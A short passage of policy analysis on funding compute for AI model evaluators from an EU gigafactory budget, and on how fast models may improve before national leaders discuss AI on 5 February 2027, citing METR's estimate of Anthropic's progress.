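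Evaluators need computing power to test advanced models, and a gigafactory could reserve some for them. An allocation worth 1% of the €30 billion would come to €300 million, three times the five-year cost assumed earlier for a small monitoring unit.

National leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, nearly five months after von der Leyen's speech. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, they will improve as much in that time as they previously did in more than nine months.
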